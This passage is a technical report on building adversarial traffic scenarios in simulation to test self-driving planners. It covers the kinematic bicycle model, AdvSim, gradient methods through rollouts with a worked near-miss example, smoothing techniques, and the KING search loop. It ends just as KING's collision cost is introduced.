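# Adversarial traffic agents optimized by backpropagation through differentiable vehicle models

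## Background: testing a planner by changing how other cars drive

The planner of a self-driving car is the software that chooses the car's trajectory or directly sets its steering and acceleration. Engineers write some planners as explicit rules and train others as neural networks, which the literature calls driving policies. Much of the testing takes place in simulation, where crashes don't injure anyone. The simulated car that the planner drives is called the ego vehicle. A scenario consists of a map, the starting states of all road users, and their motion over a fixed number of timesteps. A rollout is one simulation of a scenario from start to finish.

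A tester can look for weaknesses in a planner by changing how other cars drive until the ego vehicle crashes. The cars the tester controls are called adversarial agents. Some methods find their motion by gradient descent. They compute how each steering and acceleration command of these cars affects a measure of closeness to a collision, then adjust the commands to make a collision more likely.

### Why ordinary traffic is a weak test

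Close calls are rare in recorded driving. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) reports the time to collision in recorded scenes, meaning the seconds left before two vehicles would collide if neither changed course. With the ego vehicle on its recorded path, this time fell below one second in 0.07% of scenes and below three seconds in 4.72%. A planner can therefore drive through many recorded scenes without having to avoid anyone.

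Some such tests seem to depend little on the other cars. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot, which carry the road layout but nothing about current traffic. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, the planner scored 93.7 out of 100 with its cameras and 91.1 without them. It managed this partly by driving more slowly where traffic is usually dense. These scores come from the first version of NAVSIM, in which the planner outputs a single four-second trajectory and the other cars move as recorded. The same substitution lowered the score far more on Bench2Drive, whose scenarios run in the CARLA driving simulator and require more interaction, so the weakness lies in particular benchmarks rather than in simulation generally.

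Scripted traffic covers only the conflicts its writer thought of. In the industrial practice described in *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), an expert writes a scene with one or two important actors, and a program then varies their positions and speeds. The script is also the same for every planner, as *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) points out about CARLA's hand-written scenarios, and a planner can become used to it. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of roughly 150 metres with exactly one critical event each, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that models are exposed to the test towns during training. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tested seven recent driving models on new CARLA scenarios and found widespread overfitting and shortcut learning.

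An adversarial scenario starts with ordinary traffic and changes how the other cars drive to cause problems for the planner under test. It can produce conflicts that nobody scripted.

### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the planner receives a scene and returns one plan, which it cannot revise. The tester compares the plan with a recording or checks it against the motion of the other cars. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle executes the plan, the simulator updates the scene, and the planner plans again from the car's new position. *CriticalScenes* (2026) argues that strong open-loop results do not necessarily carry over to safety-critical situations in closed loop, because a trajectory that looks reasonable compared with a recording may turn out differently after repeated replanning.

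Even when a planner drives the ego vehicle in closed loop, the tester must still choose how the other cars behave, and that choice affects what a collision shows about the planner. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran four planners in closed loop among cars that replayed their recorded motion. Between 39% and 47% of episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed car drove into the back of an ego vehicle that had departed from its own recorded motion. When the other cars could brake, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, but this change was not significant.

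The adversarial agents in this report fall between replayed and reactive traffic. They follow a fixed list of commands during each rollout, so they do not brake if the ego vehicle stops unexpectedly. The search then revises the commands before the next rollout, based on what the ego vehicle did.

### The kinematic bicycle model

If testers could move the other cars freely, they could produce a collision simply by placing a car on top of the ego vehicle. To prevent this, they usually change only a car's controls (its acceleration and steering at each timestep) and compute the resulting motion with a vehicle model, commonly the kinematic bicycle model. This model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes what the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls "ideal no-slip contact" with the road.

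Let $x_t, y_t$ be the position of the car's centre of mass at timestep $t$, $\psi_t$ its heading and $v_t$ its speed. The controls are the acceleration $a_t$ and the front-wheel steering angle $\delta_t$. With wheelbase $L$, distance $b$ from the rear axle to the centre of mass and timestep length $\Delta t$, the update in *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (2020) is

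$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \Delta t\, v_t \cos(\psi_t + \beta_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \Delta t\, v_t \sin(\psi_t + \beta_t)$$

$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \Delta t\, \frac{v_t}{L} \cos\beta_t \tan\delta_t$$

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \Delta t\, a_t$$

where $\beta_t = \arctan\left(\frac{b}{L}\tan\delta_t\right)$ is the angle between the car's long axis and the direction in which its centre of mass travels. Position depends on the old speed, so braking at step $t$ first shows up in the position at step $t+2$. Some implementations differ here. *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021), which uses the model to simulate many cars at once, updates the speed first and moves the car with the new value.

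The equations prevent the optimizer from making a car slide sideways or turn on the spot. A car's direction of travel depends only on its heading and steering angle. Its heading changes in proportion to its speed, so a stationary car keeps the same heading at any steering angle.

The kinematic bicycle model leaves out tyre forces, so it can predict turns that a real car could not make. *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, by Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, uses a test car with a wheelbase of 2.84 metres and a maximum steering angle of 37 degrees. At full lock, the model sends this car round a circle of about 4 metres' radius at any speed. At 10 m/s, that requires a sideways acceleration of about 24 m/s², roughly two and a half times gravity and well beyond what ordinary tyres can provide. The model is reasonably accurate in gentler driving. When Kong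 and colleagues drove the car round a winding track at an average of 13.8 m/s and predicted its position 0.8 seconds ahead using 100-millisecond steps, the mean error was 0.40 metres, compared with 0.27 metres for a model with simple tyre forces. The gap widens in hard cornering, where a real car runs wider than the bicycle model predicts.

The equations also contain no actuator delay and no limits, so the steering can jump from full left to full right between two timesteps, and the speed can grow without bound. Users of the model have to add limits themselves. Kong and colleagues capped the steering rate at 10 degrees per second. According to *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), the simulator PufferDrive uses steering rate as the control and clips the steering angle at 0.667 radians and the vehicle's speed at 40 m/s.

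### The optimization problem

Suppose there are $N$ adversarial agents and $T$ timesteps. Write $u$ for the full list of their controls and $S(u)$ for the rollout that results when the agents follow $u$ and the ego vehicle follows its planner. The search is then for

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \; C_{\text{col}}(S(u)) + \lambda\, C_{\text{other}}(S(u)) + \gamma\, C_{\text{road}}(S(u)).$$

The collision cost $C_{\text{col}}$ is usually some distance between the ego vehicle and an adversarial agent. Distance guides the search better than whether a collision occurred, because a miss by ten centimetres and a miss by fifty metres both count as "no collision". The other terms penalize adversarial agents for hitting third parties and for leaving the road, and the weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much those violations count relative to getting closer to the ego vehicle. If the weights are too small,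 an adversarial agent may drive across the pavement to cause a crash.

Each agent has two controls per timestep, so $N$ agents over $T$ timesteps have $N \times T \times 2$ variables. The largest setting Hanselmann and colleagues used has 4 agents over 80 timesteps (20 seconds of driving), which gives $4 \times 80 \times 2 = 640$ variables, or 160 per agent. Trying just three values for each of the 640 variables would take $3^{640}$ rollouts, a number with more than 300 digits. The variables also interact, because turning the wheel early changes every later position.

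### AdvSim: searching without gradients

Searching over bicycle-model controls predates the gradient methods. In AdvSim, Wang and colleagues changed a car's acceleration and rate of change of curvature at each timestep, and to some extent its starting state. They targeted complete driving systems that take in raw data from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, so they had to edit the sensor data for every candidate. They removed the car's laser points from the recording and inserted simulated ones at its new position, accounting for whatever the car now blocked from the scanner's view. Then they ran the driving system and scored its plan, giving higher scores to collisions and departures from what the human driver had done.

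They used black-box optimization, which relies only on the scores of repeated trials. To keep the driving plausible, they drew 200,000 random trajectories for each altered car, within bounds such as 2 m/s² of acceleration or braking, and discarded any that left the road or hit another road user. They then replaced each candidate with the nearest remaining trajectory.

Changing how one other car drove raised the share of scenes in which P3, a neural planner, collided within five seconds from 8.5% to 32.0%. P3 plans by forecasting which parts of the road others will occupy. For NMP, another neural planner, the share rose from 14.5% to 42.2%. P3 crashed in only 6.8% to 14.0% of the scenarios built against three other systems, compared with 32.0% of those built against it, which is good evidence that tailoring a scenario to the planner reveals failures that a shared script would miss.

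These figures are open-loop, though. Each system received one second of sensor data and committed to a five-second plan, so some of the crashes might not have happened if it could have replanned and braked after two seconds.

Bayesian optimization did best among the search algorithms. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next trial. On P3, it reached a 28.5% collision rate after 75 trials, while a genetic algorithm needed 1,600 trials to reach 23.3%. Altering more cars did not help much. The collision rate peaked at 33.5% with two altered cars and fell to 26.9% with five. Wang and colleagues suspect that physically plausible combinations become harder to find as the number of cars grows.

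### What a gradient offers and what it requires

A black-box trial returns one number, which measures how bad the scenario was for the planner but doesn't show which of the 640 controls to change. Nudging each control separately and rerunning the simulation would take 641 rollouts for a single step of improvement. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, applies the chain rule backwards through the rollout to compute the slope of that number with respect to every control, using one forward and one backward pass. Its advantage over trial and error should therefore grow with the number of agents and timesteps.

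Backpropagation needs a usable derivative for every operation between a control and the cost. The bicycle model provides these because it consists of sines, cosines and products. Hard limits are more difficult to handle, because a clip is flat beyond its threshold and passes no gradient back. For this reason, Hanselmann and colleagues, in the *Supplementary Material for KING* (2022), used a smooth approximation instead of the hard rule that keeps a car from rolling backwards.

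The planner is a larger obstacle to computing gradients than the vehicle model, which belongs to the tester. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the target model, and a black-box attack as one that can only query it. For the methods here, white-box access means being able to compute gradients through the planner. Having the planner's code may not be enough. If the planner takes camera images, the gradient must also pass through the renderer, and *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) judges this computationally infeasible for a direct attack. A tester with black-box access can still differentiate through the adversarial agents' own motion and ignore how the planner would respond to a small change. KING makes this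 approximation. Another option is a learned traffic model, which *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses to drive an adversary against a black-box planner.

A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to the current controls, so descent can end in a local optimum, a set of controls that no small change improves although a better set exists elsewhere. In AdvSim, methods that estimate a gradient from repeated trials did worse than Bayesian optimization. Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to a cost function that did not vary smoothly with the controls, a problem that exact derivatives would not have fixed.

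### When a collision counts

An adversarial agent that tries to crash can hit almost any car, and testers learn nothing about the planner if the agent swerves into the ego vehicle's door half a second before impact. Uninformative collisions happen even when the recorded traffic is unaltered. In the tests of *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*, an ego vehicle that held its velocity had a collision that was not its fault in 10.35% of recorded scenes, and one that was its fault in 8.00%.

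Researchers therefore ask whether a scenario is solvable, meaning that the ego vehicle has some feasible trajectory that avoids the collision. This doesn't depend on who is at fault. If another car runs a red light, that car is to blame for the crash, but an attentive driver might have braked in time, and a developer would want the planner to do the same.

AdvSim keeps every scenario solvable by discarding any adversarial trajectory that touches the path the human driver took in the recording. That path stays collision-free, so developers can retrain the planner to imitate it. This guarantee relies partly on hindsight, because the human driver never faced the altered car and might not have chosen that path if they had.

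Hanselmann and colleagues check whether a finished scenario is solvable by letting a rule-based expert drive the ego vehicle through it. They count the scenario as solvable if the expert gets through safely. The expert receives the exact state of every nearby car, which a real planner has to infer from sensors. It predicts up to four seconds ahead, assuming the other cars keep their current steering and throttle, and brakes if it predicts a collision. If the expert succeeds, a safe way through existed, but the check may misclassify a scenario as unsolvable when a driver could escape only by steering around the other car or speeding up.

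## A worked example: the gradient of a near miss

To improve a scenario by gradient descent, a tester needs the derivative of the collision cost with respect to every control, including controls that act many seconds before the cars come close. The chain rule gives this derivative as a product of matrices, one for each timestep between the control and the near miss. Part of the derivative describes how the control moves the adversarial agent, and the rest describes how the ego vehicle reacts to that movement.

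### Differentiating through a rollout

Take a single adversarial agent. Let $z_t$ be its state at timestep $t$ (position, heading and speed), $u_t$ its controls, and $e_t$ the state of the ego vehicle. One timestep of the simulation is then

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t, u_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(e_t, z_t).$$

The function $f$ is the vehicle model. The function $g$ covers everything on the ego vehicle's side. The simulator produces the planner's input, such as a camera image, the planner computes controls from it, and the vehicle model applies those controls.

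Suppose the cost $c$ depends on where both cars are at the final timestep $T$. A small change in $u_k$ first affects $z_{k+1}$, and the matrix $B_k = \partial z_{k+1}/\partial u_k$ determines by how much. Each later timestep multiplies the change by $A_t = \partial z_{t+1}/\partial z_t$. These matrices of partial derivatives are called Jacobians.

The change also reaches the ego vehicle. At each timestep $j$ the planner receives a slightly different scene, which alters the ego vehicle's next state by $K_j = \partial e_{j+1}/\partial z_j$. That alteration then carries forward through the ego vehicle's own Jacobians, $E_t = \partial e_{t+1}/\partial e_t$. Adding up all these routes gives

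$$\frac{dc}{du_k} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial c}{\partial z_T}\, A_{T-1}\cdots A_{k+1} B_k}_{\text{direct path}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial c}{\partial e_T} \sum_{j=k+1}^{T-1} E_{T-1}\cdots E_{j+1}\, K_j\, A_{j-1}\cdots A_{k+1} B_k}_{\text{indirect path}}.$$

If the cost depends on several timesteps, the gradient is the sum of one such expression per timestep. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) derives the same product of Jacobians for any system that applies one function repeatedly, including physics simulators and deep neural networks.

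Hanselmann and colleagues named the two paths. The direct path uses only the cost and the vehicle model, both of which the tester supplies. The planner appears only in $K_j$ and $E_t$, so only the indirect path needs white-box access and a differentiable planner input. KING omits the indirect path.

### A near miss computed by hand

This example is invented. The ego vehicle drives along the line $y = 0$ at 10 m/s and reaches $x = 40$ m at $t = 4$ s. The adversarial agent starts at $(40, -30)$, heads north at 6 m/s, and can change only its acceleration. Timesteps last one second, and each position update uses the speed at the start of the step, as in the bicycle model given earlier.

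If the agent never accelerates, it covers 24 metres in four seconds and is still 6 metres short when the ego vehicle crosses its path. With accelerations $a_0$ to $a_3$, its speeds over the four timesteps are $6$, $6+a_0$, $6+a_0+a_1$ and $6+a_0+a_1+a_2$, so its final position is

$$y_4 = -6 + 3a_0 + 2a_1 + a_2.$$

The last acceleration, $a_3$, changes the speed only after the final position update and drops out.

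The cost is $y_4^2/2$, half the squared distance between the two centres, and it starts at 18. The cost's derivative with respect to each acceleration is $y_4$ times that acceleration's coefficient, so the gradient is $(-18, -12, -6, 0)$.

Backpropagation reaches the same numbers through the Jacobians. The agent's state is $(y, v)$, and each timestep has

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

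The backward pass starts from the derivative of the cost with respect to the final state, $(-6, 0)$, and multiplies by $A$ once for each timestep it goes back, giving $(-6, -6)$, $(-6, -12)$ and $(-6, -18)$. Multiplying each of these four vectors by $B$ picks out its second entry, which gives 0, −6, −12 and −18 from the last timestep to the first.

The negative signs mean that more acceleration lowers the cost. Accelerating in the first second helps three times as much as accelerating in the third, because the extra speed adds distance for three seconds instead of one. A descent step of size 1/14 sets the accelerations to $(1.29, 0.86, 0.43, 0)$ m/s². These raise $y_4$ by exactly 6 metres, which closes the gap in a single step. The accelerations are also gentle, well within the 2 m/s² limit that Wang and colleagues used in AdvSim.

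### When the ego vehicle yields

So far the ego vehicle has ignored the other car. Suppose instead that its planner measures the other car's speed once, at $t = 1$ s, and yields by 4 metres for every metre per second above 6. The measured speed is $6 + a_0$, so the ego vehicle ends at $x = 40 - 4a_0$. The cost now needs a second term for the gap along the road:

$$c = \frac{y_4^2}{2} + \frac{(x - 40)^2}{2}.$$

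With the accelerations found above, the adversarial agent arrives at the crossing point on time, but the ego vehicle stops about 5.1 metres short. The cost is 13.2. The direct path treats the ego vehicle's final position as a constant. Since the agent is already at $y = 0$ and cannot move sideways, the direct gradient is zero for all four accelerations, and the search stalls.

The indirect path adds the missing term. The derivative of the cost with respect to the ego vehicle's position is −5.14, and each unit of $a_0$ moves that position by −4 metres, so the full gradient is about $(20.6, 0, 0, 0)$. The positive sign means the agent should accelerate less in the first second. A step of size 1/20 cuts $a_0$ from 1.29 to 0.26 and lowers the cost to 5.3. Further steps converge to $(0, 2.4, 1.2, 0)$. The agent now holds its speed until the planner has taken its measurement, then accelerates,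 when the ego vehicle can no longer respond, and the cars meet at the crossing point.

A small reduction in $a_0$ would have lowered the cost at the point where the direct search stalled, so that point is not a local optimum. The direct gradient always points along $(3, 2, 1, 0)$ in this example, so the search ends at the same accelerations whatever its step size. The direct and full gradients are identical at the start, because the ego vehicle has not yet yielded and the second cost term is zero. They differ only once the planner begins to avoid the collision.

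An agent that could steer might escape the stall, because the direct gradient would then include a turn towards the stopped ego vehicle. The search could continue by moving the agent towards it.

Leaving the ego vehicle's reaction out of the gradient is a milder simplification than leaving it out of the simulation. The open-loop tests in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) record the ego vehicle's trajectory in unaltered traffic, build the attack against that recording, and only then rerun the scenario with the ego vehicle free to react. In the example, this procedure would produce an attack that hits the recorded vehicle perfectly but misses the reacting one by 5.1 metres. *KG-ASG* (2026) warns that open-loop success rates are biased for this reason. Its method gives the scenario generator the ego vehicle's executed trajectory and the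 smallest distance reached, and the generator may try again for up to five rounds.

A search along the direct path simulates the ego vehicle's reaction afresh in every rollout, but computes each gradient as if the ego vehicle will repeat exactly what it just did. The recent paper *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* drops this assumption. Its cost function draws the adversarial agent towards the path that a differentiable copy of the planner predicts for the altered scene, and a timing term makes both cars reach the meeting point together.

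### Why a yes-or-no collision test gives no gradient

Both costs above are distances, but the tester cares about whether the cars collide. If each car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, then in the version where the ego vehicle does not yield, the cars overlap at $t = 4$ s whenever $y_4$ lies between −3.15 and 3.15. A collision test returns 0 at $y_4 = -6$, −5 and −4. Its slope is zero at all these points, so the gradient with respect to every control is zero. At −3.15 the test jumps from 0 to 1, so its slope is undefined there.

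This problem remains even in software written to be differentiable. Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation*, trained driving controllers by backpropagating through Waymax, a differentiable driving simulator. They differentiated the cars' positions rather than Waymax's collision and road-departure outputs, which are only true or false.

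A yes-or-no term can also cause problems that are easy to miss when it is one of several terms in an objective. *VisFly-Lab* (2026) describes a drone-racing task with a fixed bonus for flying through a gate. The bonus counts towards the score but contributes nothing to the gradient, so training improves only the other terms. Similarly, a fixed penalty for leaving the road in an adversarial scenario would worsen the score but provide no gradient to steer the car back.

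One fix is to replace the jump with a steep but continuous ramp, such as the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{d/\tau})$, where $d$ is the gap between the cars and $\tau$ sets the width of the ramp. At $y_4 = -6$, the gap from bumper to door is 2.85 metres. Setting $\tau = 1$ metre gives a usable slope of about 0.05 per metre, but with $\tau = 0.1$ metre the slope is only about four trillionths per metre. Narrowing the ramp therefore brings it closer to the collision test but makes it less useful to a search that starts with a near miss.

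### Measuring the distance between two cars

Hanselmann and colleagues use an overlap test on the cars' bounding boxes to decide when a rollout ends, and a distance to guide the search. The distance between centres is the simplest choice and has a smooth gradient everywhere except where the centres coincide, but it ignores the cars' shapes. Two of the example cars driving side by side with their centres 2.2 metres apart have a 40-centimetre gap between them. In a rear-end crash, the centres are still 4.5 metres apart at first contact. The harmless scenario therefore scores better than the crash in a search that minimizes centre distance. The steering part of the centre-distance gradient also has faults on recorded traffic.

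The distance between the boxes accounts for their shapes. *Differentiable Collision Detection* (Montaut, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2022) starts from the standard definition of signed distance for two convex shapes. If the shapes are apart, the signed distance is the distance between their witness points, the closest pair of points with one on each shape, which an algorithm finds. If the shapes overlap, it is minus the length of the shortest shift that would separate them. The sign matters for optimization because a distance that stopped at zero would have no gradient once the boxes touched.

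For a pure distance cost, the tester can usually treat the witness points as fixed to the two cars during each gradient step. If the cost also specifies where contact should occur, for instance at the ego vehicle's door, the derivative must include the movement of the witness points, as *Robust Differentiable Collision Detection for General Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes.

Flat sides can make even the gradient of the plain distance discontinuous. When two cars drive exactly parallel in neighbouring lanes, many pairs of points are equally close. If one car turns slightly, the closest point jumps between its front and rear corners, and the gradient with respect to its heading changes sign. According to *Novel Algorithms for Smoothly Differentiable and Efficiently Vectorizable Contact Manifold Construction* (2026), existing ways of smoothing the witness points also work poorly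 when there is no unique closest pair, because adding a smoothing term to the equations converges slowly and averaging over random perturbations gives noisy estimates.

### Reducing many distances to one

A rollout produces a distance for every adversarial agent at every timestep, and these must be reduced to one number for the optimizer. The exact minimum is the natural choice, since a collision involves only one adversarial agent at one moment. Its gradient passes only through the closest agent at the timestep when that agent is closest. If a second agent is ten centimetres farther away, its controls receive no gradient from the collision cost. The closest agent or timestep can also change between iterations, which makes the gradient jump.

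Researchers met the same difficulty in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time such as "stay two metres apart throughout". Scores in this language consist of nested minima and maxima, and *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) notes that many of their gradients can be zero. A common remedy is the soft minimum

$$\widetilde{\min}_\beta(d_1, \dots, d_m) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-\beta d_i}.$$

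Its derivative with respect to $d_i$ is the weight $w_i = e^{-\beta d_i} / \sum_j e^{-\beta d_j}$. The weights add up to 1, and the smallest distance has the largest weight. The table applies this to the original near miss, with no acceleration and no yielding.

| Time | Distance between centres | Weight at β = 1 per metre | Weight at β = 0.3 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.0 m | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
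| 1 s | 38.4 m | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| 2 s | 26.9 m | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.079 |
| 3 s | 15.6 m | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.245 |
| 4 s | 6.0 m | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.642 |
| Soft minimum | | 6.00 m | 5.81 m | 1.57 m |

At $\beta = 1$ the soft minimum behaves like the exact minimum. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives more than a third of the weight to earlier timesteps, which changes the search direction. The gradient with respect to the accelerations is $(-3, -2, -1, 0)$ for the exact minimum distance and $(-2.36, -1.47, -0.64, 0)$ for the soft minimum at $\beta = 0.1$. The first acceleration now has 3.7 times the effect of the third, up from 3 times, because it also brings the cars closer at two and three seconds.

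But at $\beta = 0.1$ the soft minimum is 1.57 metres, while the centres never come closer than 6 metres. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) points out that this formula always underestimates the minimum, and *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) bounds the error by $\ln(m)/\beta$. With five timesteps and $\beta = 0.1$, that allows an error of up to 16 metres. *STLCCP* (2023) proposes averaging the exponentials instead of summing them, which gives an overestimate, here 17.7 metres, with the same error bound. The two formulas differ only by a constant, so they have identical gradients, and the direction of the error matters only to a tester who compares the value with a threshold, for example to decide when to stop.

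A third formula, $\sum_i w_i d_i$, uses the weights to average the distances. It gives 11.2 metres in the example, and its gradient behaves differently. Minimizing it pushes the cars apart at 0, 1 and 2 seconds, when the distance is far above this average, because increasing those distances would lower their weights.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weighted average becomes the plain mean over all timesteps. Every timestep then contributes, but the mean rewards staying near the ego vehicle more than hitting it. The crossing car that collides in the example has a mean distance of 25.5 metres, while a car that follows 10 metres behind the ego vehicle without touching it has a mean of 10. *STLCG++* (2025) reports a common compromise from deep learning: sharpening the formula as the optimization proceeds, so that early steps use information from many timesteps and later steps follow the true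 minimum distance more closely.

### Smoothing by random perturbation

A tester can also leave the cost as it is and average it over small random changes to the scenario. This technique, called randomized smoothing, replaces a function $g(x)$ with

$$g_\varepsilon(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[g(x + \varepsilon Z)\right],$$

where $Z$ is random noise and $\varepsilon$ sets its size. Averaging turns even a yes-or-no collision test into a smooth collision probability.

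If the agent's final position in the near miss varies with a standard deviation of 1 metre, about 0.2% of the perturbed scenarios end in a collision. The collision probability has a slope, but a batch of 100 rollouts will contain no collisions about four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 3 metres, 17% of the scenarios end in a collision and the slope is easy to estimate, but the smoothed cost no longer describes the original scenario. Optimizing it steers the agent towards hitting the ego vehicle dead centre, where most perturbed versions also collide, rather than clipping its bumper. A crash that depends on exact timing may contribute almost nothing to the average.

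The result also depends on how the tester estimates the slope. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compare two estimates. The first-order estimate differentiates each perturbed rollout and averages the results. For a yes-or-no test, every derivative is zero, so the estimate is zero and looks perfectly reliable because it doesn't vary between samples. The zeroth-order estimate uses only the outcomes. It multiplies the cost of each rollout by the perturbation that produced it, then averages. This estimate is correct on average even for a jump, but it is a form of black-box optimization and gives up the benefit of a differentiable vehicle model. Suh and colleagues prove a bound on its variance that grows with the number of timesteps times the number of inputs per timestep, which is 640 in KING's largest setting.

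Making the jump continuous does not fully fix the first-order estimate. On a very steep ramp, almost every sample has a slope near zero and a few have an enormous slope. A small batch usually misses those few, an effect Suh and colleagues call "empirical bias". *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) repeats the original experiments and confirms the effect, but finds that it matters little on standard robot-control tasks, where controlling the noise in the gradient at each timestep was enough. Adversarial driving probably resembles these tasks as long as the cost is a distance and the planner responds smoothly.

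Montaut and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to the witness points. On a shape with corners, the closest corner changes abruptly as the shape turns. Adding noise to the choice gives nearby corners a share of the weight, and for one type of noise the average has an exact formula, so it needs no sampling. In their tests, more noise made the optimization converge faster at first but end at a less precise solution. Chen and colleagues object that this method is reliable only for strictly convex shapes, which excludes flat-sided shapes such as boxes. They instead weight sample points on the surface by their distance to the other object.

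### Gradients over long rollouts

The example had four timesteps, while KING's rollouts have up to 80. A product of 80 Jacobians can become very small or very large. Over 80 timesteps, a change that shrank by 10% at each step would end at about 0.02% of its original size, while one that grew by 10% would end at about 2,000 times its original size. Metz and colleagues trace both outcomes to the eigenvalues of the Jacobians, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. Gradients vanish when the eigenvalues have magnitudes below 1 and can explode when the magnitudes are above 1.

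The bicycle model avoids both extremes. In its equations, speed affects heading and heading affects position, but neither effect runs in reverse. All eigenvalues of its Jacobian therefore equal 1, and with bounded speeds the effect of a control grows at most with the square of the number of timesteps. Early controls still affect the final position much more than late ones. For a car driving straight through 80 timesteps of 0.25 seconds, 1 m/s² of extra acceleration moves the final position by 4.9 metres if applied in the first timestep, but by only 6 centimetres if applied in the second-to-last.

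Gradients can grow exponentially along the indirect path because the ego vehicle's Jacobians $E_t$ include the planner. A planner that steadily corrects its position in the lane shrinks small disturbances, so their gradients fade. But near a decision between going first and giving way, a tiny change in the other car's speed can produce an entirely different trajectory. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) describes the general problem, in which crossing the boundary between two long-run behaviours of a system is enough to make its gradients explode.

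Metz and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot and found that the spread of its gradients grew exponentially with the number of timesteps, even though the cost averaged over random variations looked smooth. Black-box estimates can be more accurate in such cases. Contact between bodies often causes this problem. In a simulated pushing task with 200 timesteps, Suh and colleagues found that exact gradients outperformed black-box estimates when the contact was soft but did worse when it was a hundred times stiffer. KING's scenarios avoid the difficulty with contact because a rollout ends at the first collision, so the simulator never computes the impact.

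The usual remedies weaken or cut the long products, and each one distorts the gradient:

- Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation*, split a trajectory of 240 timesteps into ten segments of 24 and backpropagate within each. They warn that this biases the gradient, because a short segment leaves out later consequences.
- *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) multiplies every Jacobian by a factor below 1, so distant timesteps count for less.
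- Nachkov and colleagues cut the gradient after a single timestep. They can afford this because they compare the car with a recorded human trajectory at every timestep, so each control gets a signal from the very next position.

Truncating backpropagation does more harm when the cost gives a strong signal only near the end of the rollout, as a collision cost often does. If backpropagation in the four-second example covered only the last two timesteps, the gradient would shrink from $(-18, -12, -6, 0)$ to $(0, 0, -6, 0)$. The search could still close the 6-metre gap, but only by accelerating at 6 m/s² in the third second, more than four times the peak acceleration reached with the full gradient.

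## KING: attacking a planner without differentiating through it

KING, the search method Hanselmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses only the direct path. They explain on their conference poster that the planner and the software that renders its input then don't have to be differentiable, and that the backward pass takes much less computation. They also ran the search with the full gradient on a planner that allowed it, so their results give some idea of what is lost by using only the direct path.

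### The search loop

A search starts from ordinary traffic in one of the CARLA simulator's towns. The ego vehicle has a route through a junction, and each adversarial agent has a route that passes nearby. A rule-based expert first drives the adversarial agents along these routes without hitting anyone, and its commands are the starting point for the search (Hanselmann et al., supplement). The same expert later checks whether scenarios are solvable. It aims for 4 m/s, or 5 m/s in junctions, so the initial traffic is slow, which suits the bicycle model. The scenarios contain no traffic lights or pedestrians.

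Each iteration then goes through the same steps:

1. Roll out the scenario in closed loop for up to 80 timesteps of 0.25 seconds. At each timestep the planner receives a new observation and chooses the ego vehicle's controls, the adversarial agents apply the next controls on their lists, and the bicycle model moves all the cars.
2. Stop the search if the ego vehicle has collided with an adversarial agent. If an adversarial agent leaves the road or hits another one first, the rollout ends as a failure.
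3. Compute the cost of the rollout.
4. Backpropagate the cost through the bicycle model to the controls of the adversarial agents, treating the ego vehicle's positions as constants.
5. Update the controls with the optimizer Adam and return to the first step.

Adam divides each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient. Early controls have much larger gradients than late ones, so plain gradient descent would mostly change the first few seconds. With Adam, every control that has a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate per iteration, which Hanselmann and colleagues set to 0.005. Full throttle is 1 in CARLA, so ten iterations change such a control by roughly 5% of full throttle.

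The bicycle model stands in for CARLA's physics, which has no usable derivatives. Its parameters come from earlier work that fitted them to CARLA's default car.

### The three cost terms

Let $d_t(i,j)$ be the distance between the bounding boxes of agents $i$ and $j$ at timestep $t$, and let the ego vehicle be agent 0. The collision cost is

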